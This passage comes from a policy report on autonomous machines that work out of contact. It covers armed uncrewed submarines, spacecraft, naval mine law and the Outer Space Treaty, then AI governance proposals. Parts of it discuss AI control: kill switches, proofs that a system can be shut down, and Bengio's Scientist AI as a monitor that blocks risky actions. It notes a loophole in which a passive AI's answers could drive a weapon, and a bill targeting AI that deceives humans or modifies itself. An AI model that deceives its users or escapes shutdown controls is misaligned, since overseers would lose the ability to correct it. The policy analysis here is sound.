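- An enemy ship may surrender by changing its behaviour or showing flags and lights.
- A ship may be too badly damaged either to fight or to signal that it has given up.
- A merchant ship may or may not be carrying troops.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. A navy could program a vehicle to attack only ships that are themselves firing, but the vehicle would then be of little use for strikes or closing off an area. Warships might one day carry a surrender beacon that machines can recognise. UNIDIR describes a further difficulty caused by being out of contact. A ship's sound signature changes as its parts wear out and shipyards refit it, and new kinds of craft keep appearing, so a vehicle that nobody can update works from a list that slowly goes out of date.

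Even a correctly identified target may be unlawful to attack, because the rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sparrow thinks that judging this takes an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thinks that machines may come to judge better than people do. AI has become far better at reasoning about context since they wrote, which helps Lucas's case. But software in a submerged vehicle can reason only from its sensor data and the information its operators gave it before it left, which may not include a ceasefire signed that morning.

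Some authorities recommend having the machine refer the decision to a human supervisor whenever the risk of hitting the wrong target exceeds a set level. Sparrow and Lucas object that judging this risk may be as hard as identifying the target, and that a submarine reveals its presence by transmitting the request. The second objection is weaker if the vehicle holds fire when in doubt, because that requires no communication. The navy would miss some targets, however, and the first objection would remain, since a machine that underestimates the risk will fire when it shouldn't.

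### What "continuing supervision" means in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 seems to require more than naval law does. Article VI requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty" for the activities of companies and other non-governmental bodies in space. Under Article VIII, a state "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over any space object on its registry. A quick reading of these articles might suggest that a spacecraft acting without human input breaks the law.

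Long's *Artificial Intelligence and State Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty* comes close to that position. Long argues that a state that lets AI make a spacecraft's decisions may be failing to retain control of it, as Article VIII requires. Long also reads Article VI as implying that people must oversee or approve at least certain decisions of a company's intelligent spacecraft. The reason for this strict reading is a gap in the rules on damage. When one spacecraft damages another in space, the 1972 Liability Convention makes a state pay only if the state or persons it is responsible for are at fault. In Long's view, a machine's decision is nobody's fault in this sense, so the owner of the damaged spacecraft could be left with no claim under that convention. A duty to supervise would give the owner's government another ground for complaint.

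von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025), gives a looser account. Spacecraft are nearly all uncrewed, and governments control what happens in space by controlling the people on the ground. They do this through licences, with conditions about safe technology, and by checking afterwards that operators have adequate means of controlling their craft. On this account supervision is what an aviation authority does to an airline. Inspectors don't sit beside every pilot.

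The looser reading fits the treaty better. Under Article VI, a government supervises a company's activities. Even when a company can command its satellite at any moment, the government usually can't. A live link between company and satellite therefore wouldn't satisfy Article VI by itself, and a break in the link wouldn't violate it. The word "continuing" still means that the government can't stop supervising once it has issued a licence.

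States have also described supervision this way. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration and use of outer space* give on-site inspections or a general reporting requirement as examples of continuing supervision. SpaceX's reports to the US regulator on its satellites' automatic manoeuvres fit this description. The recommendations aren't binding, but the General Assembly adopted them without a vote in December 2013, so no government objected strongly enough to demand one.

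"Control" in Article VIII can't mean constant command either. In July 1965, NASA's Mariner 4 flew past Mars, where a signal took twelve minutes to reach it, and lost contact while it was behind the planet. Governments that agreed the treaty in January 1967 knew that spacecraft did this. If "control" meant the ability to send commands, a state would also break the treaty whenever a satellite's battery failed. Article VIII also extends to any personnel aboard, over whom a state has legal authority but no direct physical control. Von der Dunk interprets the article as a way to extend a state's jurisdiction to its spacecraft, almost as if they were territory, because no state may own any part of space.

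Long admits that a state could escape Article VIII by not registering its intelligent spacecraft. That would be harder than Long suggests, because the 1975 Registration Convention requires its members to register the objects they launch into orbit or beyond.

However, Long is right that a licence is weak supervision if the software can change its behaviour after launch, because the craft may no longer behave as it did when the regulator approved it. Von der Dunk also worries that private companies now hire so many of the best engineers that governments may be unable to judge what they are licensing. Neither problem calls for a live link. A regulator could require new tests after each software update, or forbid a craft from learning once it is out of contact.

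### Who answers for the machine

Governments don't always agree on which of them should supervise. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group on AI in space, describes a hypothetical satellite that one country operates, with AI from a company in a second, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. The treaty doesn't define "the appropriate State". One member of the group argued that the developer's country could be responsible, since probably only that country could supervise maintenance and updates. Others preferred the country that deploys and operates the spacecraft. Most legal writers think the appropriate state is at least the one with jurisdiction over the object, which in practice favours the operator's country. Choosing the operator's country is also simpler when a craft runs its software on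 board.

A state's responsibility for what its companies do in space is unusually broad. Under general international law, a state answers for a private group's use of force only if it had effective control over what the group did. Massingham and Stephens point out in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war* that Article VI sets a much lower threshold, because it treats a company's activity in space as national activity. If a company's autonomous satellite malfunctioned and wrecked another country's satellite, the company's government might, on a literal reading, have used force without intending to or even knowing about it. Massingham and Stephens consider this perverse. They think genuine mistakes might fall outside the law of armed conflict, but they found no case in which states had decided how to treat an autonomous action in space.

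The rule is simpler when a spacecraft causes damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight. The state that launched it must pay whether or not anyone was at fault, so it makes no difference whether a person or a computer was steering, or whether the link was working.

### A command link, or a timer

One rule in space law does require a command link. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, requires radio stations in space to carry devices for "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" in the *Space services* chapter of its radio rules. A satellite that won't stop transmitting can drown out other satellites' signals, so someone must be able to turn off its transmitter.

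The rule covers only the radio transmitter, so an operator who can silence a satellite may be unable to steer it. "Immediate" also has to mean as soon as the command can arrive, since a command to Voyager 1 takes a day to get there. In a 2003 circular, the ITU warned governments that designers might not be systematically including the required devices. The US version of the rule, on FindLaw's *Cessation of emissions* page, is less strict. It allows a satellite's transmissions to be ended by ground command, a timer or the limited life of its battery.

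The delegates at The Hague chose a timer as the remedy for drifting mines, which nobody could reach either. Sparrow and Lucas apply the same idea to autonomous weapons after a war. Navies must record where they lay anchored mines so that someone can remove them, but a record of where a roaming weapon started is of little use, so the weapon has to be able to make itself harmless, either on instruction or after a set period. A designer who expects the link to fail would be wise to provide both.

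The United States treats mines more leniently if it can control them remotely. Coded sound signals can switch modern mines on and off. According to Chatham House, the US position is that a navy may place such mines in international waters in peacetime without announcing them, as long as they stay inactive and don't unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea. It may lay active mines there before a war only in self-defence, and must keep forces nearby to warn approaching ships. Under this approach, these forces can make up for the lack of a communications link. Some other states think neither kind of mine belongs in international waters in peacetime.

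### Limits on place, and a review before launch

Both bodies of law also restrict where a machine may operate. Warring states may not lay mines in neutral countries' territorial waters, or off enemy ports with the sole aim of stopping merchant ships. The second rule is easy to evade because a navy can nearly always name another aim. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and from testing weapons of any kind on the Moon or other celestial bodies. It has no similar ban on conventional weapons in orbit, so it wouldn't rule out the interceptors planned for Golden Dome.

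Limits on time and area suit a machine that is out of contact because people can set them in advance and the machine can follow them without help. An extra-large submarine can check its clock. It can also keep to an area if it knows its position, though its position becomes less certain after weeks under water. A ban on attacking surrendered ships is much harder for it to follow without help.

The law has a gap for armed vehicles that travel for weeks. The 1907 convention doesn't cover them, and the rules for vessels assume a crew. The general laws of war do apply, as does Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions for the many states that have joined it. When these states develop or acquire a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. UNIDIR cites this duty in its discussion of maritime weapons, and Massingham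 and Stephens recommend a similar assessment before launch for autonomous spacecraft, even where no law strictly requires one. A serious review would have to test a submarine for the whole period it might spend out of contact, including the days when its information is out of date.

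## Does a missing link make autonomy unavoidable?

The law seldom requires a live link, so a navy rarely has to prove that it couldn't have kept one. Some people still argue that navies have no choice but to use autonomy under the sea. Even Sparrow and Lucas, who raise many ethical problems with armed UUVs, accept part of this argument. They call the capacity to operate autonomously "a requirement for an effective unmanned submersible" because any transmission may give away its position.

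Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The mission must be done.
2. No link can carry human control to the machine during the mission.
3. If people can't control the machine during the mission, the machine must make the decisions.
4. Therefore the machine must be autonomous.

Only the claim about links is a matter of physics. The others concern what people want and when they can decide.

### Testing the premises

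A mission is necessary only for some purpose. If NASA wants to study an ancient river delta on Mars, it has to send a machine there, and if the machine decides badly, NASA loses it. A navy that says it must attack ships in a certain strait is also deciding about other people's lives, and navies have misjudged what was necessary before.

*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army War College paper, describes such a case. When the First World War began, "cruiser rules" required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and see its crew to safety, before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to destroy. In February 1915 Germany, under a British blockade, declared the waters around Britain a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning. That May a U-boat sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,100 civilians. Germany held back for a time, then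 resumed the campaign in 1917, which helped bring the United States into the war against it. Germany would probably have done better without the attacks, which its commanders had called a military necessity.

No link can carry continuous control over long distances under water unless the vehicle trails a cable. Supervisory control is often possible, because a short order crosses ten kilometres of sea in seconds and a vehicle that stays silent can still receive it. People may also be able to control some weapons that navies could build. Sparrow and Lucas expect countries to defend their waters with large arrays of sensors that send targeting information to a few armed UUVs lurking nearby. A network that can send a weapon its target's location can also send it an order to hold fire, and a person can give that order if a cable connects the network to the shore. Furgolle writes that parts of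 China's Underwater Great Wall, a surveillance system for the South China Sea, seem to have such cables.

Navies also have operational reasons to want links. Furgolle points out that the fleet needs a vehicle's data while it is fresh, and that the vehicle needs new instructions as the situation changes. A vehicle that finds an enemy submarine and can't tell anyone is of little use, unless it can attack the submarine itself. The lack of a link therefore gives a navy a motive for engagement autonomy, but the navy still has alternatives.

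People can make decisions before the machine leaves, or after it reports if there is enough time for it to wait safely for their answer. The weakest step in the argument that a missing link makes autonomy unavoidable is therefore the one from "people can't control the machine now" to "the machine must decide".

### How much time does a decision allow?

A person can make a decision for a distant machine if

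T > W + R + H

Here T is the time available, from the moment the machine meets the situation to the last moment an answer would still help. W is the wait until the machine and its operators can next exchange messages. R is the round-trip time, including sending whatever the person needs to see, and H is the time the person needs to think. The table applies this condition to six decisions, using illustrative figures where the real ones vary.

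| Decision | Time available (T) | Wait (W) | Round trip (R) | Thinking (H) | Can a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to look again at an object on the seabed | 4 days | Up to 24 hours | Seconds | 1 hour | Yes |
| How to avoid a rock 100 m ahead | 27 seconds | None | 25 seconds | 10 seconds | No |
| Where a Mars rover should go next | No fixed limit | Up to a day | 25 minutes | Hours | Yes |
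| Where to land on Mars | Under 7 minutes | None | Over 22 minutes | Any | No |
| Whether to attack a passing ship, with contact once a day | 80 minutes | Up to 24 hours | Seconds | 30 minutes | Usually not |
| Whether to attack the same ship, if the vehicle may come up to ask | 80 minutes | 15 minutes | Seconds | 30 minutes | Yes |

A survey vehicle that surfaces once a day has five days of battery left when it finds something that may be a mine. Going back for another look takes about a day, so an answer stays useful for four days. Even if the vehicle doesn't surface until a day after the find, a satellite can relay the picture in seconds, and an analyst who studies it for an hour still has almost three days to spare.

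The vehicle approaching a rock travels at 5 knots, about 2.6 metres a second, and needs the last 30 metres to turn, which leaves 27 seconds for a decision. Even if a ship is listening ten kilometres away, sound takes 13 seconds to make the round trip, and a heavily compressed sonar frame takes another 12 to send at 1 kbit/s. An operator who takes ten seconds to decide would answer eight seconds too late. At 3 knots the operator would have 45 seconds and could just manage it, but a ship would have to follow the vehicle everywhere and the link could never drop. A vehicle that is out of contact for days has to steer around the rock by itself at any speed.

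The rover can stand still until planners have chosen its next destination, so waiting only reduces how far it travels. While it is driving, it can't wait for them, so AutoNav picks the path. A lander can't stop to wait for instructions.

Suppose an armed UUV has been silent for five days when it detects a warship travelling at 15 knots, and it can hit the ship anywhere within 10 nautical miles. If the ship passes straight overhead, it stays within reach for 80 minutes. If the vehicle reports only once a day, an officer's answer on whether to attack will usually arrive long after the ship has gone. If it may rise and put up an antenna, it can get an answer in 45 minutes, which is soon enough. But a ship that passes nine miles from the vehicle is within reach for only 35 minutes, so even that answer would come too late.

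In most of these cases, whether a missing link makes autonomy unavoidable depends on whether the machine can safely do nothing while it waits for instructions. A vehicle about to hit a rock can't wait, and even if stopping would prevent the collision, its software would have to stop it. A vehicle with a leak can't wait either. A machine that travels out of contact therefore usually has to navigate and handle faults autonomously, though a rover can wait out many faults.

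A weapon can nearly always hold fire without harming anyone. The exceptions are mostly defensive weapons, which must fire to save lives. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Washington think tank CNAS by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, describes two American air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Both have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to keep up with. The operators are on the spot, so their link is perfect, and they need automation because T is very short. A UUV with no sailors to protect can usually try to evade instead of firing.

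Attacking a passing ship is different, because the deadline comes from the orders. Engagement autonomy is unavoidable only if people first define the mission in a way that rules out waiting. Suppose two navies send identical vehicles to the same strait, where they have the same link and meet the same ships. One navy orders its vehicle to report warships and attack only with approval. The other orders its vehicle to sink every enemy warship that passes. Only the second vehicle needs engagement autonomy, because under its orders, every ship that gets away is a failure. Navies have long given minefields this kind of mission.

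### What a navy could do instead

One alternative to autonomy is to wait for permission, as a crewed submarine did during the Falklands War of 1982. Britain had declared an exclusion zone around the islands, and its rules limited attacks outside the zone. HMS Conqueror, a nuclear-powered submarine, was following the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano just outside it. On the morning of 2 May, the British admiral in the South Atlantic asked London to change the rules.

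According to *Decision to sink the Belgrano* (Thatcher, 1993), an extract from the former prime minister's memoirs, London sent the new order at 1.30 pm. The submarine Conqueror didn't report receiving it until after 5 pm, and sank the cruiser Belgrano just before 8 pm, killing some 321 people. A defence minister's written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1985) explains part of the delay. The signal first reached the submarine some time after 3 pm, but it was slightly garbled, and the crew needed until after 5 pm to confirm that they had understood it.

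So the order alone took more than three and a half hours to get through and be confirmed, much longer than the 80 minutes in the example. Conqueror had first sighted the cruiser the day before, according to Thatcher's *Letter to Denzil Davies MP (General Belgrano)*, and there was still time to attack because the submarine could keep up with its target. Large UUVs cruise slowly to save their batteries, so many warships can outrun them while they wait for permission. Limited battery power is a bigger obstacle to waiting than the difficulty of communicating through water.

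Permission to attack also doesn't help if the submarine loses its target. Ministers had already changed the rules to allow an attack on Argentina's aircraft carrier, but the carrier evaded the British submarine assigned to watch it. The admiral feared that the Belgrano would escape too, by crossing a shallow bank where Conqueror might lose it.

To ask for permission to attack sooner, a vehicle must surface, raise an antenna or use a relay. Furgolle suggests combining fixed listening posts with a chain of UUVs that pass messages to a surface ship, but says such networks are far from simple to build, particularly for vehicles that operate far from home. Asking by antenna reveals the vehicle only briefly, and only when it has found something worth attacking. Firing would reveal it anyway. After Conqueror's torpedoes hit, the Belgrano's escorts seem to have started hunting for a submarine. The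 drawback is greater if permission is refused, since the vehicle has exposed itself for nothing, or if the enemy detects it before it can fire.

A navy can also pre-authorise attacks within limits of area, time and target type. According to CNAS, the US military has restricted its autonomous weapons in these ways. The software compares what it detects with a library of approved targets and doesn't attack if nothing matches. The military also limits where and for how long the weapon can search. The exclusion zone and the special rule for the carrier pre-authorised attacks by human captains in a similar way, and the admiral had to ask for permission when a case fell outside them.

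Limits on area and time are connected, because a moving target may be anywhere it could have reached since it was last seen. The American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to where the ship was expected to be and searched the area the ship could have reached since the launch. A ship that can make 30 knots may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. That area grows with the square of the time, so after a day it is about 1.6 million square nautical miles, more than twice the area of the Mediterranean. A commander can have a fair idea of what else is in the smaller area, but not in the larger one.

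CNAS argues that a person who has ordered a lawful attack need not supervise every later step, and that a rule requiring constant supervision would be unrealistic. Work's example is a bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition picks its own target within seconds, so constant supervision would need 40 operators. This is a good objection to supervising every second of an attack, but it has little bearing on a UUV that finds a ship five days after its last message, because the person who ordered the attack on the vehicles knew roughly what was beneath the aircraft. CNAS proposes that anyone authorising such a weapon should have sufficient information about the target, the surroundings and the presence of civilians, a condition that becomes harder to meet each day the UUV is out of contact.

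Another alternative is for the vehicle to stop hunting and come home when it loses contact. Bell suggests that a weapon that loses communication should generally not attack, except in specific contingencies that commanders approved beforehand, within strict limits of place and time. Bell mentions two fail-safes, returning to base and switching itself off. A submarine loses contact whenever it dives, so for a UUV the trigger would have to be a missed scheduled contact, such as two days without the expected message. An enemy who could block those messages could then send the whole fleet home. The trip home may also take more than a week, although a vehicle with its weapons switched off is much less dangerous on the way.

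A navy can send a crewed submarine instead. That puts sailors at risk, costs far more and uses one of the few submarines most navies have. The link is still missing, but someone on board can make the decision.

The last alternative is to decline the mission, as the United States has done at least once. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon for finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its target library. The tests succeeded, but according to CNAS the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. The Pentagon evidently didn't think the lack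 of a link obliged it to let the weapon decide what to attack. Commanders still had to find other ways to attack the launchers or leave them alone.

### The case against waiting

A navy has good reasons to dislike these drawbacks. A vehicle that surfaces near an enemy fleet may not survive, and it may be the only vehicle for hundreds of miles. A target that leaves may sink a friendly ship the next day. Sparrow and Lucas think asking a human supervisor might work against enemies who can't jam signals or attack the communications network, but they doubt it will appeal to navies in the longer term.

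Rivals may also decide not to wait. *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots*, a 2019 article on the US Naval Institute's blog, warns that the United States could fall into an "irrecoverable disadvantage" if it doesn't adopt autonomy quickly. It cites Russia's aim for remotely controlled and autonomous systems to make up 30% of its combat power by 2030. That figure is weak evidence here because it includes machines that people steer remotely.

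The article's main argument is that commanders will no longer have time to absorb early losses and recover, and that machines will help them decide faster. This is persuasive for missile defence, where seconds matter, but less so for a vehicle that has been lying in a strait for two weeks and has over an hour to decide about a ship.

The rivalry argument is strongest when two armed UUVs meet. If one fires at once and the other comes up to request permission, the second will probably lose. A navy might accept some of these losses because nobody is aboard, but they would be hard to accept if the vehicle were guarding a convoy.

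Bell replies that unrestricted autonomy could itself become a disadvantage because it encourages brittle, easily spoofed systems and makes unintended escalation more likely. Bell gives no figures for this, but an enemy who knew which sounds made a UUV fire could, for example, play them from a decoy or near a neutral ship. Human supervisors can also be deceived, but they can compare the vehicle's report with other information, such as the neutral ship's known position.

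The main argument against letting the machine attack on its own is that its orders may be out of date. UNIDIR notes that the war could end, or political aims or military strategy could change, during a long mission. An accidental attack during a period of tension could also start a war.

In the Falklands case, Peru's president was putting forward a peace plan through Washington on the same weekend that ministers approved the attack. Thatcher writes that London first heard of the plan at 11.15 pm, more than three hours after the Belgrano sank, and that the ministers knew nothing of it when they made their decision. She denies that it would have changed anything, since Argentina had just rejected similar terms. Whether or not she was right, a prime minister with telephones and advisers was hours behind events, and a UUV that had been out of contact for two weeks would be much further behind.

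A navy that lets a ship escape may get another chance at it, but it can't undo an attack made on an out-of-date order after a ceasefire, and that attack may restart the war. Waiting is therefore the better default when the ship poses no immediate threat, and the case for firing at once is stronger the more harm the ship is about to do.

### How far are submarine captains a precedent?

Captains of crewed submarines also act without contact. UNIDIR notes that poor communications have historically required navies to give commanders at sea a great deal of freedom. Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a machine shouldn't have the same freedom.

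One answer is that this freedom has caused trouble even when people had it. On 5 May 1945 Admiral Dönitz, who was negotiating Germany's surrender, ordered all U-boats to stop attacking and return home. Hours later U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island, killing 12 of the 46 men on board. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047* records it as the last US-flagged ship sunk in the Atlantic theatre of the war. NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Mapping and Assessing Rhode Island’s Historic Submarines Using Synthetic Aperture Sonar* says it is unclear whether the U-boat's commander never received the order or ignored it. If he never received it, the sinking is an example of UNIDIR's worry about a silent weapon, but with a human crew instead of software.

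In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to a far worse mistake. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59*, the boat had not been in contact with Moscow for days, and while hiding from American ships it was too deep to receive radio signals. The Americans had sent a message that they were dropping only practice depth charges, but it never reached the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, which required the agreement of the three most senior officers on board.

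Mozgovoi (2002), in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, prints an account in which Savitsky shouts "We're going to blast them now!" but then controls his anger, consults Vasily Arkhipov and the political officer, and decides to surface. The submarine signalled that it was surfacing, and its pursuers slowed down. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Arkhipov's 1997 account implicitly confirms that the captain could have used the nuclear torpedo.

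The episode only partly supports keeping people in charge, though it is often cited as an argument for doing so. A person nearly gave the wrong order, and a rule that made him consult others, followed by a decision to surface, helped prevent it. Engineers could give an armed UUV a similar rule that makes it surface and check if it can't establish that a war is on. But the officers also doubted their own reading of the situation when the evidence seemed to point to war. Software might learn to do the same, perhaps without the stress that affects an exhausted crew, but its designers would have to show that it does so in situations they hadn't thought of.

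The comparison with a captain fails in other respects, however good the software is. A captain who commits a war crime can stand trial, and knows this when giving the order. If a machine sinks the wrong ship, a court has to look for the person responsible among the commander who sent it, the engineers, and the officials who approved it, none of whom chose that ship.

Crewed submarines also have to return when their food runs out, which limits how old their orders can become. A machine that lies on the seabed using very little power might wait much longer, unless it has a timer. A captain can justify refusing to surface and ask for instructions by the need to protect the crew, but that justification doesn't apply to an uncrewed vehicle.

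Finally, a captain commands one boat, while dozens of UUVs may run the same software and carry the same list of targets. If one of them mistakes a neutral frigate for a target, the others are likely to make the same mistake. If the vehicles are out of contact, the navy may learn of the first sinking from the news and have no quick way to correct the rest.

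## Would tool-only limits forbid these machines?

A tool-only limit would still allow today's Mars rovers and uncrewed submarines, because they run narrow software. It would forbid or delay a submarine commanded by a powerful general-purpose model, even if the submarine never lost contact with its operators. The main proposals restrict AI by what it can do or by how much computing was used to train it, and few of their clauses depend on whether anyone can reach the machine.

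### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre grades AI systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence. An appendix to his essay *Keep the Future Human* sets a threshold for each:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out long or complex tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, qualifies, but a self-driving car doesn't.
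- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, qualifies, but GPT-4 doesn't.

He thinks the worst risks arise where all three are strong. A chess program may find an unexpected move, but it can only play chess. A system that only answers questions leaves people to decide what to do with the answers. A system that has expert ability, works across a wide range of tasks and acts by itself has neither limit, and it could replace people outright.

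His rules become stricter with each strong property. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration with the developer's government | A safety case and independent audits |
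| All three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Any system above the computing caps | Banned | Banned |

Aguirre would also make the developers of systems with all three properties pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. Developers who showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable could keep the ordinary rule, under which a victim usually has to prove fault. He gives the example of a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, so it would avoid the extra liability and stay under the considerable regulation it already faces. A UUV that surveys the seabed is similarly autonomous but narrow.

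### Caps and guarantees

Two caps on computing back up these rules. An AI system could use no more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to produce any output, counting its training, and could run no faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. For comparison, Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

No submarine would come near the speed cap, which corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips drawing some 70 megawatts. Running a large language model takes far less computing power. Aguirre cites an estimate that Llama 405B, an open model from 2024, needs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second to write at about the speed of human thought. That is a third of what one H100 can do, although holding the model in memory takes about eight.

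Eight H100s draw about 5.6 kilowatts. Running them throughout a 25-day voyage would take about 17 tonnes of lithium-ion batteries, nearly the weight of the British submarine Excalibur. Running them for only an hour a day would take about 700 kilograms. Designers could therefore send a general-purpose model to sea if they used it sparingly, and the speed cap wouldn't prevent it.

The training cap is harder to get around. Engineers often make a small model by training it on the output of a large one, and Aguirre would count the large model's training as well, so a navy couldn't shrink a banned model to fit a submarine and treat it as a new one.

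Testing is a slow way to get the numerical guarantees that Aguirre wants for autonomous systems. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that an XLUUV has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous failure on a 25-day voyage, the navy would need about 3,000 voyages without such a failure, or 205 years at sea. A fleet of 36 would need nearly six years at sea, assuming the software stayed the same. Anduril's underwater vehicles have logged a combined 6,752 hours, equivalent to about 11 such voyages.

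He puts more hope in mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. In 2025 he wrote that engineers could already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expected AI to extend this to more complex programs and properties. An engineer might prove that a submarine's software never arms a torpedo after a set date, but could hardly prove that it never mistakes a ferry for a warship, because that depends on what ferries sound like.

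### What Aguirre writes about weapons

Aguirre's essay has little about weapons. He writes that any AI in weapons or command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither. He also fears that commanders will defer to good advice from AI until they only approve its decisions. He lists life-and-death decisions among the tasks people might wrongly automate, and would deal with such tasks by applying and extending existing law.

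The essay has no exemption for armed forces or for machines that work out of contact, and Aguirre counts the military exemption in the European Union's AI Act as a flaw. He would also apply stricter rules to some especially dangerous uses, even when the system is narrow. His example is an AI with expert knowledge of viruses, but the same reasoning could apply to a submarine with torpedoes.

His rules fit commercial products better than weapons. A safety case has to limit the risk of "major harm", which torpedoes are designed to cause. Governments would have to approve the safety case wherever someone could use the system, so a submarine might need approval from an enemy government. Liability wouldn't deter a navy much, because courts rarely let victims sue a government for what it does in a war.

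### A treaty that limits training

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* relies much more on computing limits. It comes from the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Governments that joined would agree never to build superintelligent AI, which the draft defines as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. They would also agree not to take steps toward it, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it.

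No one could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of GPT-4's total. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency in advance and show it their training code. Smaller runs would face no oversight. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a 100,000th of GPT-4's total. A sonar classifier that took as many would use a fiftieth of the reporting threshold.

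One rule in the draft could affect submarines because they are hard to reach. It would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one place to keep the chips at a declared site that inspectors can visit. A submarine on patrol can't be such a site, but the eight-chip server in the earlier example is below the limit.

None of the articles exempts armed forces or remotely operated machines. National security affects how inspectors check chips, and a government could withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice if it thought its supreme interests were at stake. The agency's council could also vote by a two-thirds majority to permit larger training runs for particular purposes, and the draft gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples.

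The draft restricts training and research, but no article stops a government from running an existing model unless that model is superintelligent. A navy could therefore put a general-purpose model from before the treaty in charge of a submarine. It could also train the model further on sonar recordings, using up to 10²³ operations, but it would have to report any run above 10²². The agency might treat some of this work as restricted research.

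### A bill that bans superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban any system that beats humans at most mental tasks, or that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

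Developers would also have to stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

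Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* quotes Sanders describing superintelligence as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control", but he was talking about a mind smarter than any human. The definition that Stan reports doesn't mention independence or control. A submarine with narrow software wouldn't meet it, even if nobody could reach the submarine for a week.

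An earlier definition was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Senator Sanders's office issued with the announcement on 3 September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition might already include some models on sale. Axios notes that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and that the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

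The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions, although Stan describes the second only as a warning sign. A very literal reading might cover software that decides when a military submarine releases a decoy, because the decoy is meant to deceive the people hunting the submarine. The sponsors probably mean AI that deceives its users.

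Neither the sponsors' summary nor the press reports describe an exemption for armed forces or remote machines. The summary is only a page long, and the bill could be more specific. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call.

### Plans that go further

*A Narrow Path* is another plan for preventing superintelligence. Aguirre describes it as more centralised than his own, with outright bans instead of graded rules. A single international body would carry out all development of the most advanced AI. He endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will. The plan would affect a submarine only if the navy wanted one of the most advanced models on board.

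In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed Scientist AI, a design that would have no goals of its own and take no actions. It would develop explanations of how the world works, answer questions, and estimate how certain each answer is. Bengio also suggests using it to check other AI systems by estimating the risk that a planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if that risk is too high.

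Scientist AI is a technical design, not a law, so it has no exemptions. A law that permitted only such systems would forbid every machine in this report, because even a rover's navigation software is designed to reach a destination. Bengio is worried about very capable agents and hasn't proposed such a law for robots.

Even that law would have a loophole. A navy could ask a Scientist AI how likely it is that a nearby ship is hostile, and connect the answer to a simple program that fires a submarine's weapons when the probability is above 95%. The AI would only answer a question, but the submarine would have engagement autonomy. Aguirre guards against this by not counting a system as passive if a modest modification would let it act.

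### Four machines under each proposal

The table shows how each proposal would treat two unarmed machines and two armed ones. The last row is for a hypothetical law that would allow only Scientist AI.

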